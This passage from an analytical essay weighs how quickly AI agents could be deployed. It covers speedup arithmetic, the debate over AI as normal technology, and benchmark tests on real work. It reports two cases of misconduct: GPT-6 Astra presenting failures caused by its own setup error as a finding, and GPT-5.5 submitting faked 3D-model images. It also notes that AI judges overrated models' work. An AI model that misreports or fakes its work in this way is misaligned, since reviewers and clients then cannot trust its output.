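Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The number of releases probably understates the gain, because a team that publishes a new version every month may keep doing so and put more into each one. But app stores show the same pattern. In four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in the three months after their release hasn't risen. Either the extra apps aren't very good or users need longer to find them. The data don't cover software that companies write for themselves, which is most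 of what an emergency deployment would need.

A short calculation shows why speeding up one stage has such a limited effect. If a stage takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a new feature takes ten days: four for writing, three for review, and three for testing and release. If AI writes ten times as fast, the feature takes 6.4 days, which is about 1.6 times as fast overall. Even instant writing would leave six days of other work. If AI both writes and reviews ten times as fast, the total falls to 3.7 days, three of which are testing and release.

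This assumes that every feature still needs the same amount of human work. Sometimes a team can do with less review if the code arrives in better shape. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when two inputs must always be used in fixed proportions and rises as one can more easily replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between the work AI speeds up and the human effort at the next stage. With equal weights on the two, chosen here for simplicity, output is

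$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is the work arriving from the AI-assisted stage, $H$ is human effort, and everything starts at 1. Raising $A$ to 2.5 increases output by 23%. Raising it without limit increases output by only 26%. Even then, doubling output would take about 59% more human effort, unless AI did some of that work too. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

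### Would a better AI deploy itself?

AI researchers disagree about how far that can go. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that organizations will adopt AI at their own pace, however fast the models improve. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and it took decades before they rebuilt their factories to take advantage of electric motors. Much of what an organization knows isn't written down, so an AI has to learn it on the job. Where mistakes can kill people, companies and regulators also want to see a system work reliably before they depend on it, and somebody has to take responsibility for the damage if it fails.

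Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a sharper jump. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he described a *drop-in remote worker*, an AI that would join a company much as a new employee does. It would read the company's documents, message colleagues and use the same software. The employer wouldn't have to redesign anything or train staff in prompting. Aschenbrenner thought companies might still be struggling to integrate earlier models when such a worker arrived, so the economic effect could come quite suddenly.

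Supporters of this view have a good reply to the comparison with electricity, since a motor couldn't redesign a factory. A capable AI could read the old code, interview the clerks, write the missing connections and answer everyone's questions at once. New companies could also avoid reorganizing by building around AI from the start. The larger gains in new projects at He's company fit this argument, and so does its quick switch to automated review. It had relied on human reviewers for years, but within months of the order AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were.

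Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an employer usually has some basis for trusting a new hire, such as a degree, a license or references, and can hold that person responsible. A new model has no track record in the job. It could also make the same mistakes everywhere, whereas a thousand new employees would make different ones. A start-up without old habits may take customers from a slow software company, but in an emergency it would take too long for a start-up to replace the local hospital.

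*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. It attributes the later date partly to the need for economic deployment. However, the survey told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so the 69-year gap can't be read as a forecast of how slowly organizations will adopt AI. The gap probably has more to do with how people react to the wording of a question.

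The two sides mostly argue about years or decades. An official in an emergency needs to know whether today's models can do a whole job without supervision, because only then could the official skip much of the integration.

### The tests on real work

Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief*. It judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected any of that work or sent it back for changes if a person had handed it in.

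One of the mistakes shows why checking can be hard. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the conclusions might have believed it. Someone had to look at how Astra had set up the experiment to catch the error.

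*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those newer models and four others in November. Again none met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. The test is small and covers one research group, and human drafts also need revision. The models are also improving. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. Much of the change will probably happen this way, with a company handing over one task at a time as a model becomes good enough at it.

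The Remote Labor Index, a larger test, gave similar results. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the work. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out in October 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The later tests also used stronger supporting software, so the newer models don't explain all of the increase.

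AI agents score much higher on simulated office work. ORGWorld tests whether they can handle changing duties and follow an organization's rules without constant direction over nine-hour workdays. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models scored below 20% (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). This is some of the best evidence for the drop-in worker, but only for the best models, which are also the most likely to be short of chips. Even a 70% success rate would mean failing roughly one day in every three or four. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of this sort, including the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do the whole job.

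Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this definition excludes most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### Agents that install, teach and review

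An AI can shorten its own rollout by doing part of the work. Installation is probably the easiest part to hand over, because a technician can quickly see whether the program works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as able to install and test software without help and to fix problems it sees on the screen. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. If a similar share of a hospital's installations worked, technicians would handle only the remaining 27% and could cover nearly four times as many computers in the same working time. They would first need to give the model access to those computers, which might take a careful hospital more than a day.

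Less is known about how well agents can train people. A model can answer a nurse's question at 3 a.m., so it could ease a shortage of instructors like the one at the Pentagon. But the developers at He's company produced more as they used the tools more, which suggests that practice mattered, although productive people may also choose to use AI more. If practice does matter, an AI tutor could help people learn faster, but they would still need time to find out where the tool fails in their own work.

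Review is harder to hand over to AI. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges for the Remote Labor Index, the judges overrated the newer models' work. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), reports that they scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as people did, and Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times as high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

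AI review can still help before a person sees the work. In the same tests, one agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back to another until it accepted the result. The Center for AI Safety credits this with improving the results. An agent could also run every test on a new program and point a human reviewer to the riskiest lines. If the agents' reports were accurate, this would help open-source volunteers, who were patching only about three reported flaws a day. A company might let software alone approve small changes that are easy to undo. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

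Someone with authority also has to approve the result. An agent can prepare a security file in an hour, but an official still has to accept the remaining risk. The official's boss could order a faster decision or let software make it, as He's company did, so this delay is more a choice than an unavoidable lag. Whether a faster decision is wise depends on how much the official would have learned by taking longer.

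Legal responsibility is similar. If a doctor signs a treatment plan that an AI wrote, a patient can sue the doctor, so the doctor has a reason to read it carefully. A government could remove the fear of being sued by promising to cover the damages. The United States gave makers of COVID-19 vaccines broad protection from lawsuits under a 2005 law. Such protection can speed up adoption, but it moves the cost of mistakes to taxpayers or patients and weakens one of the doctor's reasons to check the plan.

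Agents can do much less to speed up physical work or outcomes that take time to appear. They could schedule electricians better or order parts sooner, but they can't pull a cable through a wall. They could collect and analyze a medical trial's data in a day, but a question about cancers that appear within two years would still take two years to answer.

Handing more steps to agents also takes more inference compute. Spending on Anthropic's coding tool at He's company rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. At that rate, the world's roughly 30 million software engineers would spend about $77 billion a quarter, though the computing itself would cost less than customers pay for it. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter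 of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A government that used agents to make up for a shortage of reviewers and trainers could therefore soon run short of chips again.
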